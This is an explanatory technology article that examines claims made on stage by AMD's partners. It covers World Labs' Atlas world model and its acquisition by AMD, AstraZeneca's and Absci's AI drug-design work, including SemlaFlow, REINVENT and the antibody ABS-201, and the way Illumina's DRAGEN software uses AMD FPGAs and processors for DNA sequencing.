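
### How good is Atlas?

World Labs tested two abilities. For the first, it gave Atlas and five video models a single image and a camera movement, such as a pan followed by a crane shot, and paid outside raters to judge which video followed the movement better. The raters preferred Atlas 75% of the time against MiniMax H3, its closest competitor, 81% against Google's Gemini Omni Flash, and 94% against Seedance 2.5.

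The contest was uneven, though, because Atlas received the exact camera path as numbers, while the other models don't accept camera paths and had to work from a description in words. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The test shows that numbers direct a camera better than words do, but not that Atlas's videos look better, since the raters judged only the movement.

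The other test was about 3D shape. Each model received a few images with their camera poses and had to place every pixel at the correct point in space. The error is a percentage of the true distance, so a 2.5% error misplaces a point 10 metres away by about 25 centimetres. World Labs ran five specialised open-source models on the same seven collections of scenes. The table compares Atlas with the best of the five on each collection.

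| Scenes | Atlas | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| DTU (small objects) | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D (buildings, indoors and out) | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI (streets, from a car) | 6.00% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD (computer-made rooms) | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes (rooms) | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples (large objects and buildings) | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet (rooms) | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| Average of all seven | 2.53% | 2.87% |

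Atlas has the lowest average, about 12% below the next best model. It's strongest indoors. It's about even with the best specialist on streets, and one specialist beats it on Tanks and Temples. These are good results for a model that also makes videos, and the setup was fairer than in the camera test. *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, an article on a site about 3D capture, notes that all the published figures are the company's own.

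Johnson, who posts on the forum Hacker News as jcjohns (2026), sorts world models into renderers, which output views of a world; simulators, which predict how it responds to actions; and planners, which choose the actions. He places Atlas somewhere between a renderer and a simulator. Atlas can show a robot what its cameras would see from a new spot in a warehouse. To practise picking up a box, the robot also needs a program that predicts how the box will slide or fall.

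World Labs had expanded its robotics work in July by buying SceniX, a company that builds simulations for training robots. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discussed the purchase shortly afterwards. With Atlas, developers can base a simulation on a few recordings of a real task, then vary the objects, the lighting and the robot's movements to get more practice material.

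World Labs at first opened Atlas only to selected partners. The general release came on 12 November, along with a set of tools on the company's site. One of them, Viewfinder, lets people reconstruct a scene from photos and plan a camera's path through it. Another converts splats into meshes, the surfaces of joined triangles that most games use. Developers can also call Atlas from their own programs or use it with the 3D software Blender. World Labs intends to base future versions of Marble on Atlas.

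### Which chips run Frameboy?

A week before that release, World Labs put a demo of a real-time version of Atlas online, called Frameboy. Visitors choose a scene, such as a famous landmark, and steer a camera through it while a data centre sends the frames to their browser. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) reports speeds of up to 15 frames a second. At that speed, each frame, including all its diffusion steps, must be finished in 67 thousandths of a second. A video model that takes 50 steps would have to finish each in about 1.3 thousandths of a second, so the real-time version presumably uses far fewer. Films run at 24 frames a second and most games at 30 or more, so 15 will seem jerky, though it is enough to look around.

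Frameboy is a remake of the RTFM demonstration that uses a much bigger model, Atlas. World Labs says it trained Atlas on "orders of magnitude more data". RTFM was designed mainly to fill in between existing views, whereas Atlas can start from one image or a caption and generate the rest.

World Labs says Frameboy's frames come from "cloud GPUs" but doesn't name their maker. The GPUs could be AMD's, since *Investing in World Labs* (AMD, 2026) said in March that World Labs was expanding its computing on Instinct GPUs with help from AMD's cloud partners. Nvidia is just as plausible, because RTFM ran on an H100 and most cloud GPUs are Nvidia's. World Labs had already agreed to join AMD when Frameboy came out, and saying that the demonstration ran on Instinct would have been good advertising. The fact that World Labs didn't say so weakly suggests that Frameboy ran at least partly on other chips.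 World Labs' account of how it trained Atlas doesn't name the chips either.

GPUs are expensive to run, whoever makes them. World Labs admits that Frameboy needs a powerful server and "is not cheap" compared with drawing a scene on the user's own machine. If each visitor occupied one GPU that rents for $3 an hour, ten minutes of looking around would cost 50 cents. With a scene made of splats, the visitor's laptop does the drawing and World Labs pays only to send the file. So splats will probably remain the normal way to deliver a finished scene for some time, with live generation used where the user wants to keep changing things.

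The computing this requires is also part of the attraction for a chip company. If people come to explore generated worlds as often as they now ask chatbots questions, running those worlds will take an enormous number of GPUs.

### From shareholder to owner

AMD had invested in World Labs well before it bought the company. The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI' aims to give machines true 3D* reported that the investment arms of AMD, Intel and Nvidia contributed to World Labs' initial $230 million in funding. AMD says it first invested in the Series B, normally a company's second large round, so the $230 million probably covered more than one round. Li has described Su as an early investor, which may refer to AMD's money or to Su's own.

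The two companies began working together on the technology in 2025. They started with training models and speeding up inference on AMD's GPUs, according to World Labs. Li called the partnership "relatively new" at the keynote.

On 18 February 2026, six weeks after the keynote, World Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $1 billion. The investors included AMD, Nvidia, the design-software company Autodesk and the fund manager Fidelity. The round valued World Labs at $5 billion, according to *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026). AMD announced its part in the round a month later and mentioned Li's appearance at CES as a sign of how close the two companies had become.

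World Labs signed the agreement to join AMD on 28 September, four weeks after announcing Atlas. The price was $8.2 billion, all in AMD shares. That is 64% above the February valuation of $5 billion, or 37% if that figure didn't include the money raised in that round. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the total World Labs had raised by then at about $1 billion, although the two rounds add up to somewhat more.

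The companies had expected to close the deal by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. It closed early, on 13 November, the day after the general release of Atlas, and AMD announced it on the 16th. AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners, according to the filing cited in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (Kwon, 2026). AMD has roughly 1.6 billion shares, so the purchase diluted its existing shareholders by only about 1%.

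Nvidia stood to make a good profit on its stake, as Deutscher noted. Since AMD paid in shares, Nvidia presumably received some AMD stock, and so did Intel if it still held its stake.

Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports directly to Su. Johnson and Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with her. The team will keep developing its own models and also work with AMD's engineers, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). By mid-November, the "Join Us" link on World Labs' home page led to AMD's job listings.

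### What AMD wanted from a model company

A new GPU takes years to design, so AMD's engineers have to decide how much memory it needs, and how to divide its circuits between different kinds of arithmetic, long before anyone knows which models it will run. Su's stated reason for the purchase was that AMD needs to know in detail how models are changing to build the right chips for them. When the deal closed, she added that AMD had to optimise its computing platforms and its models together.

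AMD already gets advice of this sort from customers. Su said at the keynote that OpenAI's feedback had influenced the MI455X and Helios. But OpenAI mostly needs chips for language models, whereas a model like Atlas has to finish each frame for one person within a few hundredths of a second while keeping pictures of the surroundings in memory. AMD has published very few results for that kind of work. A team inside AMD can run an unfinished model on an unfinished chip and report what is slow without first consulting lawyers from two companies.

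Li's reasons mirror Su's. World Labs said it wanted to increase its scale and reach and get "closer to the hardware". In a post on X that Oreskovic quotes, Li wrote that AI without a focused hardware effort is "hobbled in efficiency" and remains "trapped in the digital world". Another, simpler motive is access to GPUs. Training bigger world models takes many of them, and a company with $1 billion in funding has to compete for them with much richer ones. At CES, Li had said she couldn't wait for AMD's next GPUs, which would let her train larger models and run them fast enough to react instantly.

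AMD and most reporters linked the purchase to robotics. Developers often train a robot's software in simulation, where it can fail thousands of times without breaking anything, but building those simulations by hand is slow. According to Deutscher, Atlas can make a virtual copy of a factory or warehouse from a few photos, including moving parts such as conveyor belts. AMD already sells chips for robots, many of them from Xilinx, the FPGA maker it bought in 2022. With World Labs, it can also offer simulations for training the robots.

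### Would it close the gap with Nvidia?

Nvidia has been selling such a combination for years. It has Omniverse for simulations, Cosmos for world models, Isaac for developing robots and GR00T for controlling humanoid ones. *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) reports two industry analysts' views on what the purchase would change. Shrish Pant of Gartner said that AMD "can't win just by selling cheaper chips", because Nvidia had won business customers with a whole ecosystem. He thought World Labs turned AMD into a supplier of everything from hardware to ready-made models. Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research said the deal could help AMD narrow the software gap through its own models as well as ROCm.

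Both analysts approved of the deal but had doubts about AMD's position before it. The summary above Singal's article says World Labs will narrow Nvidia's lead "a little", which seems about right. Atlas competes with Cosmos, and SceniX brings some knowledge of robot simulation. Neither fixes ROCm's missing or slow kernels, which affect every AMD customer, most of whom have no use for a 3D world.

Pant's idea of a full-stack supplier is also hard to reconcile with AMD's promises. World Labs said in September that the combined team would work towards "widely accessible open models". Developers can usually run an open model on whichever GPU they like, and many own Nvidia's. A popular open version of Atlas might lead to as many sales of Nvidia chips as AMD ones, unless AMD's engineers make it run noticeably better on Instinct. They are well placed to do that because the model's designers are their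 colleagues.

Some of AMD's customers may be less pleased with the purchase. Luma, for example, is also building world simulation models and will now have to compete with its chip supplier. Nvidia has competed with its customers for years without driving many of them away, but those customers have had fewer alternatives.

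## How do AstraZeneca and Absci use AMD chips to design drugs?

AstraZeneca has used AMD's GPUs to train models that propose new drug molecules, and Absci uses the GPUs to screen its antibody designs by computer. On the keynote's medical panel, AstraZeneca's Ola Engkvist said the company now delivers candidate drugs 50% faster, and Absci's Sean McClain said his company's work "wouldn't be possible" without AMD. AMD probably contributed very little to AstraZeneca's gain, because the company ran its design models on Nvidia GPUs until 2025. Absci had probably finished designing its main drug by about the time AMD became involved.

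### Small molecules and antibodies

Most pills contain a small molecule. Aspirin has 21 atoms, and most modern small-molecule drugs have fewer than about a hundred. Chemists build them step by step from simpler chemicals. Many survive the gut and enter cells, where they fit into a pocket, or hollow, in a protein and change how the protein works. A small molecule may also fit the pockets of proteins it isn't meant to target, which is a common cause of side effects.

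An antibody is a Y-shaped protein with roughly 20,000 atoms. The immune system makes antibodies to bind to viruses and other foreign substances, and drug companies produce their own versions in living cells. Patients need an injection or a drip because the gut would digest an antibody like any other protein. Antibodies are also generally too big to enter cells. But a good one can bind to a single protein among thousands, and it often stays in the blood for weeks.

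To design a small-molecule drug, a model chooses the atoms and the bonds between them. An antibody is made of chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Much of each chain varies little from one antibody to the next, so designers concentrate on six loops at the tips of the Y-shaped molecule, where it touches its target.

### From a weak hit to a candidate drug

Drug chemists work in a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing molecules, and they use the results from each batch to choose the next. According to Engkvist (2022), in *Machine Learning and AI for Drug Design*, they start with a "hit" and should have a candidate drug after about three years of repeating the cycle. The hit affects the target only weakly, and it may also affect other proteins, be toxic or break down quickly in the body, whereas the candidate drug is potent, stable and effective in animals. If each turn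 of the cycle takes four to six weeks, chemists can complete about 26 to 39 turns in three years.

AI adds a faster loop that runs on computers. A generative model proposes molecules, and other models score them on qualities such as how tightly they should bind and how easily chemists could make them. The generator then learns from the scores, and chemists make only the best molecules in the laboratory. *Accelerating drug design with AI simulation* (Janet, 2022) lists proposing molecules, screening them and predicting how to synthesise them among the uses of machine learning in early drug discovery.

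AstraZeneca's main generator, REINVENT, writes each molecule as a string of characters, much as a chatbot writes words. The usual way to train it uses two copies of the model. One copy, the prior, has learned from known molecules and stays fixed. The other, the agent, gradually learns to prefer molecules with high scores. For a molecule m with a score S(m) between 0 and 1, the training target is

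log P_target(m) = log P_prior(m) + σS(m)

where P is the probability of writing that molecule and σ sets how much the score counts. After each batch, the training program adjusts the agent to bring its own probabilities closer to the target. The prior's share in the formula helps to keep the agent from drifting towards absurd molecules that happen to fool the scoring models.

AstraZeneca runs almost 500 million scoring calculations a month on its platform for predictive models, according to slides by the company's Ghiandoni. Most of these predictions have to be quick and take little computing power. A slower method, free energy perturbation, simulates the gradual change of one molecule into another inside the protein's pocket to find out which binds more tightly. Bio-IT World's *Building a Tech-Enabled Drug Discovery Pipeline at AstraZeneca* (2022) reports that the company could run up to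 250,000 of these simulations a year, or fewer than 700 a day, after working with the software company Schrödinger and Amazon's cloud service to increase its capacity a hundredfold. The quick models therefore have to filter out nearly all the molecules before the simulations start.

Engkvist said on stage that AstraZeneca trains its generative models on several decades of experimental data. This may well give the company a bigger advantage than any chip, since competitors can rent the same GPUs but can't get the data.

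### SemlaFlow, or "seminar flow"

In Rev's transcript, Engkvist credits AMD with helping AstraZeneca scale up its drug discovery "in seminar flow", but he almost certainly said "SemlaFlow". SemlaFlow is one of three models in an August 2025 AMD article about its work with AstraZeneca, and several of SemlaFlow's designers work in Engkvist's department. The other two are REINVENT4, the current version of the generator, and SwinUNETR, which outlines tumours and other features in medical scans.

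REINVENT's strings record which atoms bond to which, but not where the atoms sit in space. A drug has to fit a three-dimensional pocket, so it helps to generate the molecule's shape as well. *SemlaFlow* (Irwin, Tibo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that generates the atoms, their positions, bonds and electric charges together.

They trained it by flow matching, which teaches a network to move random points towards real data. The formula for adding noise to video, given earlier for Luma's kind of model, is an example of the same idea. Irwin and colleagues run the clock in the other direction, so that t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is a finished molecule. If x₀ stands for random atom positions and x₁ for the positions in a real molecule, the mixture at time t is

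x_t = tx₁ + (1 − t)x₀

plus a little extra noise. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the finished molecule. Its error combines the distance of the predicted atoms from their true positions with penalties for wrong elements, bonds and charges.

The program treats elements separately because an atom can't be partly carbon and partly oxygen. It keeps the true element with probability t and otherwise picks one at random. If there were ten possible elements, a carbon atom would still appear as carbon 37% of the time at t = 0.3: 30% from keeping the true element and 7% from picking carbon at random. The program handles bonds the same way.

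To generate a new molecule:

1. The computer chooses the number of atoms and gives them random positions, elements and bonds.
2. The network predicts the finished molecule. Call its predicted positions x̃₁.
3. The computer moves each atom part of the way there, using x_(t+Δt) = x_t + (x̃₁ − x_t) · Δt/(1 − t), and revises some of the elements and bonds.
4. It repeats the prediction and the move until t reaches 1.

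Suppose t is 0.5, the step is 0.05, and an atom is three units from its predicted position. The formula moves the atom a tenth of the way, or 0.3 units. The network then makes a new prediction from the new positions, so it can correct earlier mistakes. Irwin and colleagues got better molecules by taking smaller steps towards the end.

Two other design choices make the network's task easier. Before mixing a real molecule with noise, the program rotates and renumbers the random atoms to bring them as close as possible to the real ones, so the network has shorter paths to learn. Rotating the network's input also rotates its output in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn what a molecule looks like from every angle.

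### How good are SemlaFlow's molecules?

Irwin and colleagues tested SemlaFlow on two public data sets, QM9 and GEOM Drugs. QM9 has very small molecules, while those in GEOM Drugs are closer in size to real drugs. The strongest earlier model was EQGAT-diff, a diffusion model that takes 500 steps. The table gives the results on GEOM Drugs.

| Measure | SemlaFlow, 20 steps | SemlaFlow, 100 steps | EQGAT-diff, 500 steps | Real molecules |
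|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules with the right number of bonds on every atom | 95.3% | 97.3% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Molecules that standard chemistry software accepts | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Strain per atom (kcal/mol) | 1.76 | 1.37 | 3.23 | 0.36 |
| Time to generate 1,000 molecules | 20.3 s | 99.3 s | 2,293 s | – |

Strain is the energy a molecule would release if its atoms relaxed into the nearest stable shape, so less is better. SemlaFlow's molecules are clearly less strained than EQGAT-diff's, but even with 100 steps they have almost four times the strain of real ones. SemlaFlow also produced more duplicates on QM9, where 95.4% of its molecules were unique, compared with 100% for EQGAT-diff.

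SemlaFlow's main achievement is its speed. With 20 steps, it generates molecules 113 times faster than EQGAT-diff, because it takes 25 times fewer steps and its network finishes each step about 4.5 times faster. Both networks compare every atom with every other, but SemlaFlow's network first compresses its description of each atom from 384 numbers to 64, which cuts the computation for the comparisons by a factor of up to 36.

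Generation speed matters because the scoring loop needs a constant supply of new molecules. If a project needed 64,000 molecules before the model learned what scores well, EQGAT-diff would take about 41 hours to generate them and SemlaFlow about 22 minutes, not counting scoring. Irwin and colleagues say earlier 3D models were impractical for this kind of training because they generated molecules too slowly.

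That gain came from a better algorithm, which the researchers trained on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, and AMD had no part in it. The published version of SemlaFlow would also need more work before it could design a drug, because it generates drug-like molecules without accounting for any target protein. The researchers left connecting it to a scoring loop or a particular protein pocket for later.

### What AMD's engineers changed

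AMD's engineers worked on speeding up SemlaFlow's training and did not try to speed up generation. Neralla and Sampaio report that a newer version of ROCm cut 1.8 minutes from each pass through the training data, PyTorch's compiler cut another 4.9, and switching off parameter averaging cut another 0.8. They say the model's training error and validation results stayed "fairly consistent", so the changes don't seem to have made the model noticeably worse.

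A complete training run of 200 passes went from 42 hours to 17. At $3 an hour for one GPU, that would save about $75. Researchers who want to try dozens of versions of a model would benefit more, since they could start a run in the afternoon and have the result the next morning. The saving would also grow with the amount of data. Engkvist said the purpose of the work with AMD was to scale up to handle a "large new data set", but he didn't say how large.

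AMD also reported gains for the other two models. REINVENT4 ran 41% faster on average while being adapted to produce molecules similar to a set of examples, and SwinUNETR trained up to 1.8 times faster. As with SemlaFlow, these gains are relative to untuned runs on the same AMD chip, so they don't support the article's claim that the MI300X is "the best choice" for AstraZeneca.

SemlaFlow also does little to show the benefit of the large memory on AMD's chips, because its 22 million parameters take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte. However, the data on pairs of atoms in a large batch take up far more.

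### Where does the 50% come from?

Engkvist attributed the 50% speedup to a new way of working across AstraZeneca's small-molecule projects, in which models propose and assess molecules so the laboratory runs fewer experiments. He did not give a baseline or the number of projects. If he was comparing with the three years on his 2022 slide, "50% faster" could mean that a candidate now takes 18 months, which is half the time, or two years, if work goes 1.5 times as fast.

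AstraZeneca made a similar claim to investors on 29 April 2026. Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’* reports that REINVENT had halved the time needed to identify molecular structures that could become medicines. This supports the 18-month reading, but AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, was describing the time from a concept to a lead molecule, which chemists normally still have to improve before it becomes a candidate drug. Halving that time would shorten the route to a candidate by less than half unless the later work sped up too. The article doesn't give a baseline or the number of projects either.

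A gain of this size is believable. If good predictions let chemists skip half the turns of the cycle, the time would fall by about half. But AstraZeneca could easily overestimate the gain by averaging only the projects that have finished. Suppose it adopted the new method three years ago. Every project started since then that has produced a candidate must have taken less than three years, while the slower ones are still going and aren't counted. AstraZeneca could avoid this by following all the projects that started in a given year, including those that failed.

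AI is also only one of the changes at AstraZeneca. By 2022, about 70% of the company's projects were on a design platform shared by about 1,000 scientists, according to Bio-IT World. More recently, *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI*, by He, Lai and colleagues, described how AstraZeneca's system of AI agents for drug discovery grew from a single trial agent into several that work together, with a graphical interface. Any of these changes could save time, and it would be hard to separate their effects even with the company's own records.

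AMD's GPUs can't have contributed much. AMD ran its tests of the three models in July 2025, less than six months before Engkvist spoke, and says the models had previously run on Nvidia GPUs. A project that takes even 18 months to reach a candidate would have been mostly over by the time of those tests. AMD might help with future projects, especially if bigger models trained on more of AstraZeneca's data make better predictions.

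Engkvist also said the new approach improves clinical success. That claim will take longer to check, since candidate drugs spend years in human trials and most fail.

### How a computer designs an antibody

Scientists traditionally find an antibody by giving an animal the target protein and collecting the antibodies its immune system makes, or by searching a library of billions of antibodies for one that binds to the target. They then alter the best ones to make them stronger and easier to manufacture. McClain compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack and said Absci could now create the needle.

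He did not go into the method, but a typical program for designing antibodies starts with a chosen spot on the target. A generative network, often trained by diffusion or flow matching, proposes a shape for the antibody's loops and their position against that spot. Another network picks amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure-prediction network then works out the shape from the amino acids alone, and the program keeps the design only if the two shapes match. Other models look for amino acids that might make the antibody clump or provoke an immune reaction.

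The laboratory orders DNA for the best designs, puts it into cells, and measures how well the resulting antibodies bind. These measurements can then go back into the models. The cycle is much like AstraZeneca's, except that cells do the manufacturing, and changing a single amino acid can affect how much antibody they make. McClain said that Absci tries to design for ease of manufacture, among other properties, from the start.

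### What does a million a day count?

McClain said that Absci could "screen over a million drugs in one single day". These are designs that exist only in a computer, and hardly any will reach the laboratory or become drugs. He credited the past year's work with AMD, during which Absci had scaled up its inference.

A million designs a day is about 12 a second. How impressive that is depends on how thoroughly the computer examines each one. With 100 GPUs, each design would get 8.6 seconds on one GPU, which may be enough for a quick structure prediction, and with 1,000 GPUs it would get about 86 seconds. A simple model that uses only the list of amino acids could score a million designs on far less hardware.

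A million a day is not extraordinary for a company that designs drugs by computer. AstraZeneca's 500 million calculations a month come to more than 16 million a day. The two daily figures aren't directly comparable, because AstraZeneca may run ten or more predictions on the same molecule, and a small molecule is easier to assess than an antibody.

A million a day is also tiny compared with the number of possible antibodies. If a designer varies just ten positions in the loops, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion. Screening them all at that rate would take 28,000 years. The generative model therefore has to propose good designs, and screening more of them helps less if most are bad. A better measure of Absci's progress would be the share of its top designs that bind their target in the laboratory, which McClain didn't give.

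### What the MI355X would add

In about September 2025, Absci announced its plan to use MI355X GPUs in Oracle's cloud. At the keynote four months later, McClain still spoke of "getting onto the 355s", so the million a day presumably came mostly from older chips.

McClain wanted the new chip for its memory, which he said would let Absci "contextualize the biology". He may have meant that Absci's models could include more of an antibody's surroundings. Many structure models keep a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The tip of one arm of an antibody has about 230 amino acids, so modeling it with a 200-amino-acid piece of the target takes a table of about 185,000 entries. Replacing that piece with a target of 1,000 amino acids would make the table about eight times larger. The MI355X's memory leaves room for bigger tables, but only laboratory tests can show whether modeling more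 of the surroundings leads to better drugs.

The Oracle system should also help with molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms of an antibody and its target move. MedPath's *Absci Partners with Oracle and AMD to Accelerate AI-Driven Drug Discovery Platform* reports a delay of 2.5 microseconds for messages between GPUs. Such simulations usually advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps. If several GPUs share the work and exchange atom positions once per step, a 2.5-microsecond delay adds about 21 minutes in total, and a 10-microsecond delay would add about 83 minutes. The delay depends partly on AMD's GPUs, but also heavily on Oracle's network.

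### One antibody for two diseases

McClain told the audience that AI might "cure baldness" before long. He said Absci was also developing a drug for endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, often causing severe pain. The same antibody, ABS-201, is meant to treat both conditions. It blocks the receptor for prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in producing breast milk. Prolactin also seems to push hair follicles out of their growth phase, and researchers think it contributes to endometriosis.

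Absci's *ABS-201™ for Androgenetic Alopecia* calls the drug "potential best-in-class", a phrase companies use when rival drugs work the same way. So the AI contributed the design of a good antibody against the receptor, and the idea of blocking the receptor may have come from elsewhere.

Absci (2025) announced on 4 December 2025, a month before the keynote, that the first healthy volunteers had received ABS-201. The trial, HEADLINE, is a combined Phase 1/2a study that tests first whether the drug is safe and then whether it works. It began with single doses, which increased from one group to the next. In March, Absci (2026) said three groups had received their doses without safety problems. Later groups, made up of people with androgenetic alopecia, or common inherited hair loss, receive repeated doses.

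The first substantial results came on 24 June, when Absci (2026) reported that volunteers in all the single-dose groups appeared to tolerate the drug well. Dermatology Times' *Interim Trial Results and Preclinical Data Highlight Potential of ABS-201* (2026) reports on 32 volunteers, with doses of 150 to 1,800 milligrams given through a drip. None had a serious adverse event, and most side effects were mild, with headache the most common.

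Thirty-two people are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. Even if all of them had received the drug, a serious side effect that affects 9% of patients would have about a one in 20 chance of not appearing in any of them. The data were also still blinded, which normally means that some of the volunteers received a placebo. A treatment for hair loss has to be very safe, because the people who take it are otherwise healthy and may use it for years.

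The antibody's estimated half-life is at least 65 days, compared with around three weeks for an ordinary antibody. If a patient's blood contains an amount A₀ of the drug at the start, the amount left after d days is roughly

A = A₀ · 2^(−d/65)

After 90 days, 38% of the drug remains, whereas an antibody with a half-life of 21 days would be down to 5%. Absci therefore hopes to give only two or three injections over six months, which would be convenient for patients. The long half-life isn't strong evidence for designing drugs with AI, because engineers have known for about 20 years how to make antibodies last longer by changing a few amino acids in the stem of the Y. It also means that a patient who reacts badly can't get rid of the drug quickly.

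None of these results show whether ABS-201 grows hair. The encouraging evidence for that came from laboratory work, including tests on human tissue outside the body. Absci scheduled the trial's first results on effectiveness for the second half of 2026 and the full results for early 2027. The endometriosis treatment, which McClain hoped would change the course of that disease, was at an even earlier stage. Absci told investors in May that it expected to start a Phase 2 trial for endometriosis in the fourth quarter, according to MarketBeat (2026).

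Absci should have enough money to continue the work for now. Absci (2026) reported in August that it had raised $100 million, including $40 million from the drug maker Eli Lilly, and could pay for its operations into the second half of 2028.

### Would it have been possible without AMD?

After describing the hair-loss and endometriosis programmes, McClain said that this was what AI drug discovery was all about and that "this wouldn't be possible" without the computing partnership with AMD. A listener could easily have concluded that AMD's chips had helped design ABS-201.

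The dates make it unlikely that AMD chips helped design ABS-201. AMD invested in Absci around January 2025, about 11 months before the first volunteer received the drug. After settling on an antibody's amino acids, a company has to create cells that produce it, grow and purify enough for a trial, test it in animals, and get permission from regulators before giving it to a person. This usually takes a year or more, so Absci must have settled on ABS-201 by about the time AMD invested, or very soon afterwards. The MI355X can't have played any part in the design, because Absci announced its plan to use that chip only about three months before the first dose.

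McClain may have meant something broader, such as Absci's ability to run so many designs at once, and AMD's help with that was probably valuable. But Absci was designing antibodies before AMD invested, so it must have had other computers, and it could presumably have rented more.

Newer projects are more likely to have benefited from AMD's chips. In May 2026, more than a year after AMD's investment, Absci (2026) added a second prolactin drug, ABS-202, to its pipeline. Absci could have designed ABS-202 largely on AMD's chips, but outsiders can't know unless it publishes when and where it ran the design work.

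## What do AMD chips do inside Illumina's DNA sequencers?

AMD's chips do most of the computing that turns the output of Illumina's largest sequencers into a list of the differences between a person's DNA and a standard genome. FPGAs match fragments of DNA against the standard genome, while EPYC processors organise the data and calculate the final results. The technique is more than ten years old and uses very little AI.

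### How a sequencer reads DNA

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which scientists write as A, C, G and T. A human genome has about 3 billion of these letters. Illumina's machines can't read a chain that long from end to end, so labs first break many copies of it into pieces a few hundred letters long. The breaks fall in different places in each copy, so the pieces overlap.

Inside the machine, the pieces stick to a glass plate, and enzymes copy each one into a small cluster of identical strands. The sequencer then washes fluorescently dyed letters over the plate. One letter attaches to each strand, a laser makes the dyes glow, and a camera photographs the plate. Illumina's newer machines need only two dyes for the four letters. One letter carries the first dye, another carries the second, a third carries both, and G stays dark. The machine then removes the dyes and repeats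 the process for the next letter. About 150 rounds give a "read" of 150 letters from one end of every piece, and another 150 rounds cover the other end.

Software turns the brightness of each cluster into letters during the run. It also gives each letter a quality score

Q = −10 log₁₀ p

where p is the estimated chance that the letter is wrong. A score of 30 means one error in 1,000 letters. At that rate, a single reading of the genome would contain 3 million errors, almost as many as the 4 million or so single-letter differences that a person really has from the standard genome.

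Laboratories therefore read each position about 30 times on average, which produces 90 billion letters per genome, or 600 million reads of 150 letters. At two bits per letter, they would fill 22.5 gigabytes. A plain text file with one byte for each letter and one for its quality score would take 180 gigabytes. The NovaSeq X Plus, Illumina's most productive sequencer, can handle 128 genomes in one run, or 77 billion reads and 23 terabytes of text.

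### Which chip does what?

The reads come out in no useful order, so software has to work out where each one belongs. Illumina uses DRAGEN (Dynamic Read Analysis for GENomics), which the Californian company Edico Genome developed. Illumina (2018) announced in May 2018 that it had bought Edico. The price was $100 million, according to Bio-IT World's *Illumina Announces Acquisition Of Edico Genome* (2018).

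*A 26-hour system of highly sensitive whole genome sequencing* (Miller, Farrow and colleagues, 2015) explains how an early version divides the work. The team included Edico employees.

| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Find each read's place on the standard genome | FPGA |
| Sort the reads by position and mark duplicates | Processor |
| Find places that seem to differ and assemble possible sequences for them | Processor |
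| Calculate how well each read fits each possible sequence | FPGA |
| Work out which sequences the person has | Processor |

The FPGA handles the steps that repeat one fixed calculation an enormous number of times. The other steps involve more varied decisions and run in ordinary software, which programmers can change more easily. The NovaSeq X Plus runs this software on EPYC processors, whereas Miller and colleagues used Intel processors.

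### Matching a read to the genome

DRAGEN first builds an index of where short sequences occur in the standard genome and loads it into memory on the FPGA's own board. The FPGA then handles each read as follows:

1. It takes overlapping 21-letter "seeds" from the read, starting at every second letter. A read of 150 letters gives 65 seeds.
2. It looks up each seed in the index. The genome has many repeats, so if a seed occurs in more than 16 places, the circuit lengthens the seed and looks again.
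3. It scores the read against each candidate place, allowing for wrong letters but not for missing or extra ones.
4. Where gaps might improve the score, it makes a fuller comparison with the Smith-Waterman algorithm.
5. It picks the place where both reads from the same piece of DNA fit well and lie a plausible distance apart.

For one genome, step 2 alone means about 39 billion lookups. Step 4 involves more arithmetic. The Smith-Waterman algorithm fills in a table with a row for each letter of the read and a column for each letter of the genome nearby. In a simple version, the score in row i and column j is

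H(i, j) = max[0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g]

where s is positive if the two letters match and negative if they don't, and g is the penalty for skipping a letter. The highest score in the table marks the end of the best match.

Each score depends only on the scores above it, to its left, and diagonally above to the left. A circuit can therefore calculate all the scores along a diagonal line from bottom left to top right at once. DRAGEN's circuit has 56 scoring units in such a line, which moves one position across or down with every tick of the chip's clock. It can process a 150-letter read in about 300 ticks, filling up to 16,800 cells of the table.

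A processor core that filled one cell at a time, with six instructions per cell, would need about 100,000 instructions for the same job. The real gap is smaller because modern processors can apply one instruction to dozens of small numbers, and their clocks run roughly ten times faster than an FPGA's. But a processor uses much of its area and power to fetch instructions and support any kind of program, while on an FPGA engineers can use that space for more copies of the matching circuit.

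*Review of applications of high-throughput sequencing in personalized medicine* notes that FPGAs can greatly outperform GPUs on highly regular parallel work but are much harder to program. A chip with fixed circuits could be faster still, but Illumina couldn't improve those circuits after selling the machine.

### Telling a mutation from a mistake

Suppose 30 reads cover one position and a single read shows an unexpected letter. People have two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. If both copies have the standard letter and each read has a one in 1,000 chance of showing this error, the probability of the result is 0.001 × 0.999²⁹, or about 0.001. If one copy has the unexpected letter, each read is equally likely to show either letter, and the probability is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The result is therefore about a million times more likely if the letter is an error.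 If 15 of the 30 reads showed the letter, a real difference would be by far the better explanation.

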